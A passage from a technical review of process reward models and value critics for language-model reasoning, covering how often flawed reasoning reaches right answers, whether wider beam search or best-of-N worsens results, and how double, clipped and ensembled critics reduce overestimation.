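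PRISM's loss improves ranking but leaves scores uncalibrated. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 0.1 to both doesn't change it, and a score on its own has no fixed meaning.

### How often does flawed reasoning reach the right answer?

Rollout labels are more harmful if wrong steps often lead to right answers. Zheng and colleagues had experts check 200 right answers to grade-school problems and 500 from each of three harder sets.

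| Problem set | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH, competitions | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH, olympiads | 51.8% |

No model had a notably higher rate than the others, and every model's rate rose with difficulty. These rates are shares of right answers, so they don't mean that half of all attempts at olympiad problems succeed through bad reasoning.

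The mistakes vary widely in seriousness. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that finds x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks only for the absolute value of x. In another solution, a confused derivation arrives at the correct x = 1003 with no justification, which the paper calls a "miracle step". *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a Llama model answering a hard competition problem without intermediate calculations. On that set of problems, general models skipped steps and made more logical errors, so they reached right answers through flawed reasoning far more often than models specialised in mathematics.

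Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' solutions to 500 MATH problems with reference solutions. Mismatches between the answer and the reasoning were extremely rare for every model. The researchers argue that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right one.

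The results were different for models that judge which of two responses is better, where a guess is right half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and one smaller judge did so in 44%. So the number of possible answers matters, but the argument applies better to lucky guesses than to mistakes that don't affect the answer, such as the wrong sign on x.

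Difficulty can explain why the 2026 result is so far below the 52% for Omni-MATH, but it can't easily explain the gap with the 18.8% for MATH, since both studies drew their problems from that set. The choice of models may matter, because ProcessBench used open models from 2024, some with only 1.5 billion parameters, and stronger models may make fewer mistakes on the way to a right answer. But Zheng and colleagues saw no large differences between models, even though theirs ranged up to 72 billion parameters.

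The choice of judge and the definition of a flaw seem at least as important. ProcessBench counts a missing condition or justification as an error. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) goes further and instructs a language-model judge to treat guesses and skipped steps as flaws. A judge that compares a solution with a reference may overlook such gaps if the main steps agree. The PRMBench results show that language models also miss many errors that people find, but a reference seems to help them. On 49 critiques with human labels, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini was right 73% of the time when it judged a critique directly, and up to 94% when it compared the critique with one written by a person.

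The human figures are also uncertain. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because the annotators couldn't agree on them, and annotators agreed less readily on flawed solutions than on sound ones. The true rates could therefore be higher than those in the table, depending on how one counts the disputed cases.

None of these studies had both kinds of judge assess the same solutions, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the judging. The expert labels are the better evidence for the older open models, and by those labels the rate on MATH is nearly one right answer in five. The rate for newer models may well be much lower on problems of that difficulty, but the 2026 study tested nothing harder than MATH, and the expert figures rise steeply on harder problems.

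## Does searching more widely make answers worse?

If a scorer often accepts flawed steps, searching more widely could improve answers by giving it more sound candidates, or worsen them by giving it more flawed candidates that it overrates. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that in best-of-N, where an imperfect reward model picks one of N answers, raising N eventually lowers the true quality of the answer picked. Researchers have since studied whether the same happens in search over reasoning steps.

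### A predicted limit on width

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument that wide search makes answers worse. It models a single selection in a beam search, where exactly one of n candidate steps is correct. The correct step's true quality is D higher than that of the wrong ones. The scorer adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to every candidate.

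The correct candidate gets one draw of noise, which averages zero. The best of the wrong candidates has the luckiest of n − 1 draws, and for large n that bonus averages about s√(2 ln(n − 1)). When the bonus exceeds D, the best wrong step outscores the correct one on average. Setting the two equal gives the largest useful pool:

n_max = 1 + exp(D² / (2s²))

In their experiments, a beam of width k keeps k prefixes and samples k continuations of each, so every selection has k² candidates. The largest useful k is therefore the square root of n_max, rounded down. The last column below uses the exact average instead of their approximation for the bonus.

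| D/s | n_max | Widest useful beam | Largest useful pool, exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 28 |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 | about 60 |

The limit is very sensitive to the scorer's quality because it depends exponentially on the square of D/s. It is also conservative, because the approximation overstates the bonus in small pools. With 15 wrong candidates, the approximation gives a bonus of 2.33 standard deviations, but the true average is 1.74.

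Dalal and colleagues give two further reasons to treat the limit as a lower bound. A beam keeps several candidates, so one wrong step that scores well by chance doesn't eliminate the correct one, and real pools often contain more than one correct step. Strictly, the formula gives a width up to which search should help. The paper often describes search beyond that width as harmful, but the formula doesn't show this.

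### The shrinking share of correct steps

Even in the model, choosing by score still helps at the limit. With D/s = 2.33 and 16 candidates, the correct step has the highest score 70% of the time, while a random pick would be correct 6% of the time.

The success rate falls as n grows because the model has only one correct candidate, however large the pool. That candidate makes up half of a pool of two but only 1/64 of a pool of 64. A real policy that writes a correct step a quarter of the time should produce about 16 correct steps in a pool of 64. The table compares the two assumptions for a poor scorer, with D equal to s.

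| Candidates | Top step correct, if one candidate is correct | Random pick, if one candidate is correct | Top step correct, if a quarter are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 25% | 55% |
| 16 | 26% | 6% | 67% |
| 64 | 11% | 2% | 78% |

If the share of correct steps stays constant and the scorer is equally noisy for correct and wrong steps, its selections improve as the pool grows. This matches Gui and colleagues' equal-noise result, since a higher score then always means a better chance of being correct. Equal random noise therefore can't explain why widening a selection would make answers worse. That would take a systematic fault in the scorer, noisier scores for wrong steps, or some other damage from the search, such as lost variety.

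### The MR-BEN experiment

Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They used two scorers and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model that wrote it; more predictable text scored higher. The other was the Math-Shepherd PRM.

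| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Change, width 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% | +0.1 |
| Llama | perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% | −5.4 |
| Mistral | perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% | −3.9 |
| Qwen | PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% | +3.4 |
| Llama | PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% | +6.2 |
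| Mistral | PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% | +8.9 |

The scorers clearly differ, and the evidence that perplexity didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it hurt. Llama's result at width 4 has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the drop of 5.4 points is about one and a half times the combined error, and Mistral's is a little less. These errors include differences between subjects, so comparing results subject by subject might be more decisive.

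The experiment is a weak test of the formula because Dalal and colleagues didn't measure D or s. They inferred the limit from the results, setting it at 1 where accuracy was flat or fell and at least 4 where it rose. The PRM runs stopped at width 4, where one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a single GPU. Accuracy with the PRM hadn't started to fall by then, so the predicted decline at greater widths is unconfirmed.

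They also looked at individual choices on biology questions, where Mistral's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 59.7% with perplexity scoring. In 25 cases, a single chain was right and the width-4 search was wrong, yet the search's chain consistently had the higher score, which they call reward inversion. But a search that picks high-scoring chains will nearly always return a higher score than one unselected chain, whether its answer is right or wrong. A fair test would also look at cases where search turned a wrong answer into a right one.

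In one traced choice, a wrong chain beat a right one by only 0.009. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the top two candidates scored less than 0.1 apart. The scorer may have been choosing almost at random in these cases, but near-ties do no harm when the two candidates are equally good.

### Why perplexity might mislead

A model gives the same text the same perplexity every time, so perplexity isn't noisy in the usual sense. Its errors arise because it measures how predictable text is, and stock phrases and repetition are predictable whether or not the reasoning is valid. Perplexity therefore probably acts like the fluency bonus described earlier. In four reward inversions that Dalal and colleagues list, the search found a wrong chain that was much more predictable than the single chain. Its lead ranged from 1.2 to 3.9, compared with 0.009 in the traced near-tie.

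The assumption that the errors are independent is also doubtful. It is based on the fact that each candidate is sampled by the policy and rated by the scorer separately. But if perplexity favours a certain style, all candidates in that style share the error.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies beam search that scores each prefix by its log-probability, one token at a time. It proves that, under one condition, a version that first discards improbable tokens becomes less likely to lose the right prefix as it takes more samples or widens the beam. The condition is that at every length the right prefix has a higher average log-probability than any other prefix, by some minimum margin.

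Without that condition, they construct a case in which a beam of width 1 loses the best chain at least three times in four, however many samples it takes. More samples don't help because they reduce only random error, and here the probabilities themselves are misleading. The condition is hard to meet because a correct solution sometimes needs a surprising step. He and colleagues ran their main tests on a simulated language model, so those tests don't show how often real models meet the condition.

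The same paper contains a real case of a search favouring overestimated tokens. The search estimates token probabilities by counting samples. If a token with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 appears once in 100 samples, its estimate is 1%, which is a thousand times too high. Enough of these overestimated tokens can push the right one out of the beam, so the improved version discards tokens with low estimates. The paper's proof that the ordinary version fails requires a vocabulary of well over six million tokens, far larger than real ones. A system that reads the probabilities directly from the model avoids the problem.

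### Search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independent sampling of the same number of complete chains. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on each of two problem sets, GSM8K and MATH. The scorers were a value model trained on final answers and a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels.

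With one finished chain, PRM-guided search on GSM8K led by more than 20 percentage points. It was behind at 16 chains, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. The gap at 32 chains was larger on MATH, where search trailed by about 20 points with the value model and nearly 30 with the PRM.

These figures measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one chain is correct. With a single chain, coverage is the same as accuracy, so only the single-chain comparison reflects what a user would receive, and search does better there. But search samples eight candidate steps for every one it keeps, so it generates roughly eight times as much text per finished chain.

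Search also loses coverage for a reason unrelated to overestimation. Suppose a problem has two plausible approaches, exactly one of which works, and the evidence favours the first by 60% to 40%. An accurate scorer gives them 0.6 and 0.4. A search that follows those scores could use the first approach for all 32 chains, and would then solve at most 60% of such problems. Independent sampling would try both approaches and solve nearly all the problems at least once. But if the system must return one answer, the first approach is still more likely to be right.

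Most of the search curves kept rising as Yu and colleagues added chains, but more slowly than the curves for repeated sampling. They found clearer evidence of harm when they held the number of kept prefixes at eight and sampled more candidates for those places. On MATH and a harder test set, this did not improve coverage and sometimes lowered it.

The deficit grew with problem difficulty. With the value model and 32 chains, search trailed by 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and by 24 on the hardest. When the hardest level was left out of the training data, search trailed by 33 points on that level.

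To find the cause, they traced the failures of value-model search with 64 candidates and eight kept prefixes. In 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and problem set, the search dropped every valid prefix at some step. They counted a prefix as valid if at least one of its rollouts (four on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) succeeded, the same rule as Math-Shepherd's hard labels. This rule also counts many weak prefixes as valid, so some of the dropped prefixes were probably unlikely to lead to a correct answer, and the percentages probably overstate the share of failures caused by bad selection.

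Another of their results is harder to dismiss. Instead of keeping the eight highest-scoring prefixes, they drew prefixes at random with probabilities that depended on the scores. At the most random setting, the weights for scores of 0 and 1 differ by only about 10%, so the scores barely affect the draw. This method still kept at least one valid prefix more often than the top-eight rule did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K and 6.1 on MATH. On problems of a difficulty missing from the training data, the gain was 11.2 points. Part of the reason may be that random draws are more varied, since the eight highest-scoring prefixes can be near copies of each other.

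### Steering or choosing at the end

Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of a single returned answer, using a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and the Qwen-PRM-7B scorer on 23 problem sets.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 chains | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Best-of-8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Greedy search, best of 6 next steps | 71.6% | 56 million |
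| Greedy search, best of 20 next steps | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes kept | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| At least one of 8 chains correct | 79.8% | 82 million |

No tree search beat best-of-8. The shortfalls of beam search and Monte Carlo tree search weren't statistically significant, so the result shows that those two methods wasted computation rather than that they made answers worse. Monte Carlo tree search's average also depends heavily on one set of science questions, where it scored 31.7% against 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, it would be slightly ahead, at 73.0% against 72.6%, though with 11 times the computation.

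Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring unfinished prefix anywhere in the tree, did much worse than the other methods. It got 46.0% of problems right and reached a final answer on 53%. This is probably because it compares prefixes of different lengths. A short prefix has had fewer chances to lose points, so the search keeps going back to the beginning instead of finishing a chain.

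Cinquin and colleagues attribute the disappointing results to unreliable early scores. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a chain and about 0.37 ten steps before it. Even perfect scores would correlate less with the outcome at earlier steps, because later steps can still go wrong. In the tank problem, perfect values have a correlation of 0.70 with the outcome after the first step and 1 at the end. So the lower correlation doesn't prove that the PRM judges early steps badly. But beam search starts discarding chains when the scores are least informative, and it can't recover them later.

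The difference between steering and choosing is much sharper in a newer paper, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, which reports results for both with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 500 MATH problems. A single chain from this model is right 65.8% of the time. The best-of-N column averages results over pools of 8 to 128 chains. The beam search keeps four prefixes, chosen from 16, 32 or 48 candidates.

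| Scorer | Best-of-N | Beam search, 16 candidates | Beam search, 32 candidates | Beam search, 48 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on human step labels | 76.0% | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| Value model trained on final answers | 77.9% | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 79.9% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| The paper's own method | 78.3% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

A scorer that is good at choosing among finished chains can apparently still be bad at guiding the search. The PRM trained on human labels raised accuracy by 10 points when it was used to choose among finished chains, but when it was used to guide the search, accuracy fell 3 to 6 points below that of a single unguided chain. These results come from separate experiments, so differences in generation settings may explain some of the gap.

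The paper's own scorer learns from both step labels and final answers. At each step, it estimates the chance that a sound chain will go wrong and the chance that a flawed one will recover. With this scorer, tripling the number of candidates raised accuracy by 3.8 points on MATH and by 4.4 on a set of Chinese exam problems. With the other three scorers, widening the search changed the MATH results by less than 2 points overall. The choice of scorer mattered far more, as the best and worst differed by 18 points at 48 candidates.

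### Where search succeeded

Wang, Zhou and colleagues got their 6-point gain over a majority vote using a reasoning model that writes very long chains. Weighting the vote by their value model's scores, without any search, gave 3.5 of those points, and search added the other 2.5.

To test whether the search needed the value model, they chose intermediate blocks at random and kept everything else the same. Accuracy was lower at every budget they tried, so the model's scores for unfinished chains helped.

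Their search makes few selections, and each is mild. Its chains average about 11,200 tokens, or about three 4,096-token blocks. The best setting sampled two continuations for each prefix it kept, so it discarded only half of the candidates each time. Harsher selection gave lower accuracy, and so did smaller blocks, which require more frequent selection.

When Wang, Zhou and colleagues returned the highest-scoring chain instead of taking a final vote, search no longer had a clear advantage over simple best-of-N. We would expect this if single high scores were often too high, but voting also helps when the scorer is merely imprecise, so we can't tell from this result which kind of error the scorer made.

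Some of the benefit may come from avoiding unfinished chains. Up to half of the unguided model's chains hit the length limit, and the value model learned to give such chains a low value. Search shortened the average chain by 12%.

Search's advantage over a majority vote shrank as the policy became less like the small model that had produced the training data. The lead was 5.9 points with a policy of 7 billion parameters. With 14 billion it was 1.4 points, and search lost by 7.4 on one of the four competitions. Search gained less than half a point with two older PRMs, which had been trained on much shorter solutions.

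How much search helps can also depend on which model generates the solutions. In *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), beam search got 73% of MATH problems right with a small Qwen model, against 61% for best-of-N with a PRM. With a Llama model, beam search got 56% and best-of-N got 62%. The PRM is based on a Qwen model, so it may have scored Qwen's unfinished solutions more accurately than Llama's, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

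None of these experiments steered a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so they don't show whether step-level search still helps or hurts the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Rare wrong answers

Li and colleagues also examined what kind of chain best-of-N selects when it picks a wrong answer. For each problem, they took the highest-scoring wrong answer and counted how often the same answer appeared in the pool. In most cases it appeared fewer than five times, and common wrong answers seldom had the highest score.

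Their explanation is that reward models learn from a limited range of solutions and judge unusual ones poorly. As the pool grows, it contains more unusual chains, and some get very high scores by mistake. Scoring errors would then vary more for flawed chains, which can make best-of-N worse as N grows. The evidence fits this explanation but isn't conclusive, because if most of the different wrong answers in a pool are rare, a rare one will often get the highest score even when the scorer treats them all alike.

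Two other observations support the explanation. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the policy's choices more varied, lowered best-of-N accuracy even where coverage stayed the same. In Monte Carlo tree search, accuracy was highest with about five branches at each point and fell with more.

They also found that larger pools led the reward model to replace a right answer with a wrong one more often, and that this happened more with reward models than with majority voting. However, they counted only changes from right to wrong. Accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing, so changes from wrong to right must have made up for most of these losses.

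Reward models did worse than a majority vote on easy problems and better on hard ones. This makes sense because most chains agree on the right answer to an easy problem, so one overrated chain doesn't change the result of a vote. On a hard problem, the right answer may appear only once or twice, too rarely to win a vote. Li and colleagues' method uses a weighted vote, stops early when the chains largely agree, and starts new chains from the best existing ones. With the PRM, it scored 76% on MATH with the Qwen model and 67% with the Llama model, both higher than beam search.

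### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Whether more sampling makes results worse also depends on how one counts wrong answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programs that a model rewrites until one passes a short set of tests. They then used a much fuller set of tests to find the wrong programs that had passed.

A correct program earned a reward of 1, returning no program earned 0, and a wrong program that passed the short tests incurred a penalty. When the penalty was four times as large as the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in the main comparison, even if computation was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

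Each attempt has the same chance of a false pass as the last, but the model solves the easy problems within a few attempts and keeps trying the hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. Suppose each further attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of producing a correct program and a 3% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. Further attempts then lower the expected reward if the penalty for a wrong program is more than a third of the reward for a correct one.

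Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had more false passes, while Iyengar reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass a fixed check more often. Both findings can be true because they use different denominators. Suppose a weak model is right 40% of the time and 15% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If every correct program also passes, 18% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, even though the tests catch a smaller share of the strong model's mistakes. Because a checker's error rates vary with the model that writes the answers, Iyengar recommends measuring them again whenever that model changes.

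## Do double, clipped and ensembled critics correct the error?

The usual remedy for overestimation is to train two or more critics and combine their estimates. This has worked well in video games and robot simulations, but it corrects only the errors that the critics don't share. Critics built from the same pretrained language model tend to share many errors.

### One critic chooses, another evaluates

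Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best next step and to say how much that step is worth. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning gives the two jobs to different critics, V₁ and V₂. To update V₁ for an unfinished prefix s, it finds the next step a* with the highest V₁(s + a), then sets:

target for V₁ = γ · V₂(s + a*)

Only one critic, chosen at random, learns from each experience, and the critics swap roles when V₂ learns. They therefore learn from separate data. If their errors are independent, V₂ is no more likely to overrate a step that V₁ overrates than any other step.

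In the tank problem, with independent errors of up to 0.1 either way, the highest of the four noisy values averages 0.93, although the best opening step is worth 0.9. Double Q-learning's target averages 0.896, which is below 0.9 because V₁ picks step B, worth 0.8, about 4% of the time. The target is an unbiased estimate of the value of the step V₁ picks, so on average it underestimates the best step if V₁ sometimes picks a worse one.

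Double DQN is a cheaper version for deep networks. DQN, a form of Q-learning that plays Atari games from the screen image, already keeps an older copy of its network to compute targets. In Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and the older copy evaluates it:

target = γ · V_old(s + a*), where a* has the highest V_current(s + a)

In games, the target also includes the reward for the current move. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated in all 49 games they tested. With settings tuned for DQN, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human player's. It scored higher than DQN in 30 games, including Asterix (up from 70% to 180%), and lower in 18, including Centipede (down from 63% to 21%).

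The older copy provides only a weak check on the current network's estimates, because it is the same network at an earlier stage of training. Just after each refresh, the two are identical, so Double DQN is the same as ordinary Q-learning. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) instead trained two critics, each using the other to evaluate its choices. They compared three designs with Double DQN on 57 Atari games.

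| What the two critics share | Overestimation | Typical score compared with Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| All layers except the last | lower than Double DQN's in 42 games | 31% higher |
| Only the image-processing layers | lower still, often negative | 32% higher |
| Nothing | lowest, often negative | 23% higher |

The first design outscored Double DQN in 47 of the 57 games. Each critic in these designs received half as many updates as Double DQN's network, which could by itself reduce overestimation. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore doubled the number of updates on 11 games. The first design still overestimated less than Double DQN.

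Giving each critic its own store of past experience reduced overestimation further, but it slightly lowered scores for the first design and substantially lowered them for the fully separate networks. Making the critics more independent reduced upward bias but did not always improve play, probably because sharing layers and data helps a network learn.

### Taking the lower of two estimates

In robot control, an action is a set of continuous motor forces, so a program can't list every action and pick the best. Instead, it trains a policy to choose actions that the critic scores highly. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that this also causes overestimation, because the policy moves towards actions the critic overrates.

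Of the two existing remedies tried first, Double DQN's approach made little difference because the policy changes so slowly that the current and older networks are nearly the same. Double Q-learning with two policies and two critics worked better but left some overestimation. The critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates, so their errors weren't independent. For some states, the second critic's estimate was even higher than the first's, which was already too high.

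Their own method, TD3, therefore uses the lower of the two estimates as the target for both critics:

target = γ · min(V₁(s + a), V₂(s + a)), where a is the action the policy chooses

TD3 takes both estimates from older copies of the critics and makes two other changes to stabilise training. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that the minimum of the two estimates may be too low. They argue that underestimation does less harm than overestimation, because the policy avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread their errors. The table shows average returns in four simulated tasks. The methods in the last three columns keep TD3's other changes.

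| Task | TD3 | Without the minimum | Double Q-learning instead | Double DQN's approach instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,434 | 10,307 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 1,774 | 2,156 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 3,100 | 3,117 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 2,446 | 1,092 |

The minimum was essential in Ant, a four-legged robot, and of no benefit in HalfCheetah.

Maxmin Q-learning extends the minimum to any number of critics and brings back the explicit choice among actions. With N critics, the target is:

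target = γ · max over next steps of (the lowest of V₁(s + a), …, V_N(s + a))

Lan and colleagues calculated its bias under Thrun and Schwartz's assumptions of m equally good actions and independent errors spread evenly between −e and +e. The average error per backup is:

γ · e · (1 − 2t), where t is the product of k / (k + 1/N) for k = 1 to m

With one critic, t is 1/(m + 1), which gives Thrun and Schwartz's formula. The table applies the formula to the earlier case of six steps, errors of up to 0.1 and no discounting, and ignores the cap on probabilities.

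| Critics | Error per backup | Error after ten backups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.071 | +0.71 |
| 2 | +0.032 | +0.32 |
| 3 | +0.005 | +0.05 |
| 4 | −0.013 | −0.13 |
| 8 | −0.049 | −0.49 |

Three critics seem to correct the error almost exactly here, but the best number depends on how the candidate steps compare. If one step is far better than the rest, taking the maximum over steps adds no bias, and taking the minimum over critics only lowers the estimate. Two critics would then underestimate the value by 0.033 per backup. The same two critics would therefore overrate a prefix followed by many equally good steps and underrate a prefix with only one good continuation. A correction that is right on average could still rank those two prefixes in the wrong order.

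The calculation also assumes that adding critics doesn't make each one noisier. Lan and colleagues show that if the critics split a fixed amount of data, the range of each one's errors grows with the square root of N.

Maxmin did as well as or better than the alternatives on seven small games. In the two games where the number of critics was varied, more critics meant slower learning at first but better final scores. Maxmin was also much more stable on a driving task with very noisy rewards. At the highest noise level, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps.

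Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, keep a larger ensemble but take the minimum over only a few randomly chosen members at each update. Their method is called REDQ. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives its target, without the immediate reward, as:

target = γ · max over next steps of (the lowest estimate in a random subset of the critics)

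The size of the subset controls how far the target is lowered, so adding critics can reduce noise without lowering the target further. REDQ updates its critics many times for each new piece of data, which would normally let more error build up. On simulated robots, it matched a leading method that learns a model of its environment.

### When the correction goes too far

Ren, Zhu and colleagues found in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) that underestimation can also trap a learner in a bad solution. In their example, an agent can stay where it is and earn 1.1 per step, or move to a second state and earn 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth 110 and moving is worth 100. The critics' errors are spread evenly between −1 and +1, which is small compared with the difference of 10.

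Suppose the agent values the first state at 100.162. Staying then appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162 = 100.26, and moving 100. The errors are large enough to hide this gap, so the first critic chooses to stay only 62% of the time. The second critic fairly values that mix of choices at 0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100, or about 100.16, so the agent's estimate stays too low.

A fixed point is an estimate that reproduces itself on average. This example has three, at 100.162, 101.159 and the correct 110. The clipped minimum also has several in a slightly modified example. Ren and colleagues leave open whether ordinary Q-learning can have more than one. They compare the extra fixed points to saddle points in optimization, where learning can stall for a long time without getting stuck permanently.

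This trap depends on a loop, because the value of staying in a state includes the value of that same state one step later. A reasoning chain with a separate estimate for every prefix has no such loop, so working back from the finished chains would give only one solution. For reasoning, the more obvious problem is ordinary underestimation.

### Why independence matters

If two estimates of the same value have normally distributed errors with equal standard deviations and a correlation of r, the lower one is on average 0.56 × √(1 − r) standard deviations below the true value. This reduction shrinks as r rises, and so does the correction from double Q-learning. With double Q-learning, if the candidate steps are equally good, a fraction r of the original overestimate remains, because the second critic tends to overrate the step that the first one overrated.

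| Correlation between the critics' errors | Excess left by Double Q-learning | How far the minimum lowers an estimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.06 |

These figures measure how inflated the values are. Double Q-learning can't improve the ranking in a single selection, because V₁ still chooses the step and the second critic only gives a fairer value for it. To change the choice, a search has to rank candidates by a combined score, such as the average or the lower of the two critics' values.

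A combined score can help a lot when the noise is unequal. In the earlier example, where the scores of flawed steps were four times as noisy as those of sound steps, the highest-scoring flawed step beat the highest-scoring sound step on average once there were seven of each. The table shows how many of each it takes for this to happen with two critics.

| Score used for ranking | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.9 |
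|---|---|---|
| One critic | 7 | 7 |
| Average of two critics | 21 | 8 |
| Lower of two critics | about 74 | about 10 |

When the critics' errors are independent, taking the minimum of their estimates works very well here because it lowers the values of flawed steps by 0.11 on average and those of sound steps by only 0.03. Nearly all of this protection disappears when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging the estimates also reduces noise, but at that correlation even an unlimited number of critics would reduce it by only 5%.

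Averaging two critics can rank candidates more accurately than taking their minimum. If the noise has the same distribution for every candidate, the minimum lowers all the values equally on average, which doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking's accuracy then depends on how much noise is left. With two independent critics, the average leaves 0.71 standard deviations of noise and the minimum leaves 0.83.

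Neither averaging two critics nor taking their minimum removes an error that both make. If both add 0.3 to the value of fluent chains, the average and the minimum include the same 0.3.

### Two critics from one language model

Most step-value models for language models are trained on targets that don't take a maximum over estimates, so Double Q-learning would have little to correct in them. Extra critics could still reduce other errors, but two systems show that it is hard to make the critics differ enough.

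*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains language models to act over several turns, for example in a game of Twenty Questions or an online shop. A critic estimates the value of each whole message. To limit overestimation, the method trains two copies of the critic and uses the lower estimates to judge how much better a message is than the policy's average. To save memory, both copies share one language model that encodes the text, and only the small output networks on top are separate.

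ArCHer needed at least 100 times fewer samples than PPO to reach the same score in Twenty Questions. But Zhou and colleagues' main ablations vary the amount of stored experience, the models used and an extra baseline, so they don't show what the second set of estimates contributed. In the Atari experiments, overestimation was highest when the two critics shared most of their layers. ArCHer's critics share a whole encoder, so their errors are probably strongly correlated too.

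Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) observed this problem directly in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*. To save compute, they wanted small critics to guide a much larger policy during PPO training on mathematics. One small critic was less effective than a full-sized one, so they added a second and averaged the two. This barely helped, because the critics gave nearly identical values throughout training. Both had started from the same pretrained model, with only their output layers different, and learned from the same data, whereas critics in classical reinforcement learning start from different random weights.

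To solve this, Liu and colleagues split the data within each question. The policy generates a group of answers to each question, typically 32, and each critic trains on a different half, so both critics train on every question but never on the same answer. They didn't split all the data at random because each critic might then overfit to different kinds of answer, and in extreme cases the policy's training could collapse. With the split within questions, the critics' values differed clearly and the policy learned better.

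The full method also uses the disagreement between the critics in two ways:

- It ignores the 20% of positions where the critics agree most when it updates the policy, on the grounds that there is little left to learn from them.
- It stops encouraging varied choices at the 20% of positions where they disagree most, which are often filler words.

The full method beat ordinary PPO by more than 6% with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% with 8-billion and 14-billion policies. These gains come from the full method, so they overstate the effect of the second critic alone. A single 1.7-billion-parameter critic could not reliably guide the 14-billion policy, but two could. Using more than two critics brought no comparable improvement.

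Averaging the critics' values worked better than taking the lower one. Liu and colleagues infer that overestimation isn't a dominant problem when language models are trained with reinforcement learning. That fits how these critics learn, because their targets are the returns of answers the policy wrote and involve no maximum over estimates. With little upward bias to remove, taking the minimum mostly makes estimates too low. But the comparison covered only training, with one policy size and one critic size, both from the Qwen3 family. A search that picks the highest of many scores could still benefit from taking the minimum.

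### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

Researchers have studied shared errors more thoroughly in reward models for whole answers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained several smaller ones to imitate it. They scored each answer by the ensemble's lowest score or by its average score minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-N, both methods almost eliminated the fall in true quality that a single reward model caused at large N, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, both methods reduced the fall, and they prevented it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy.

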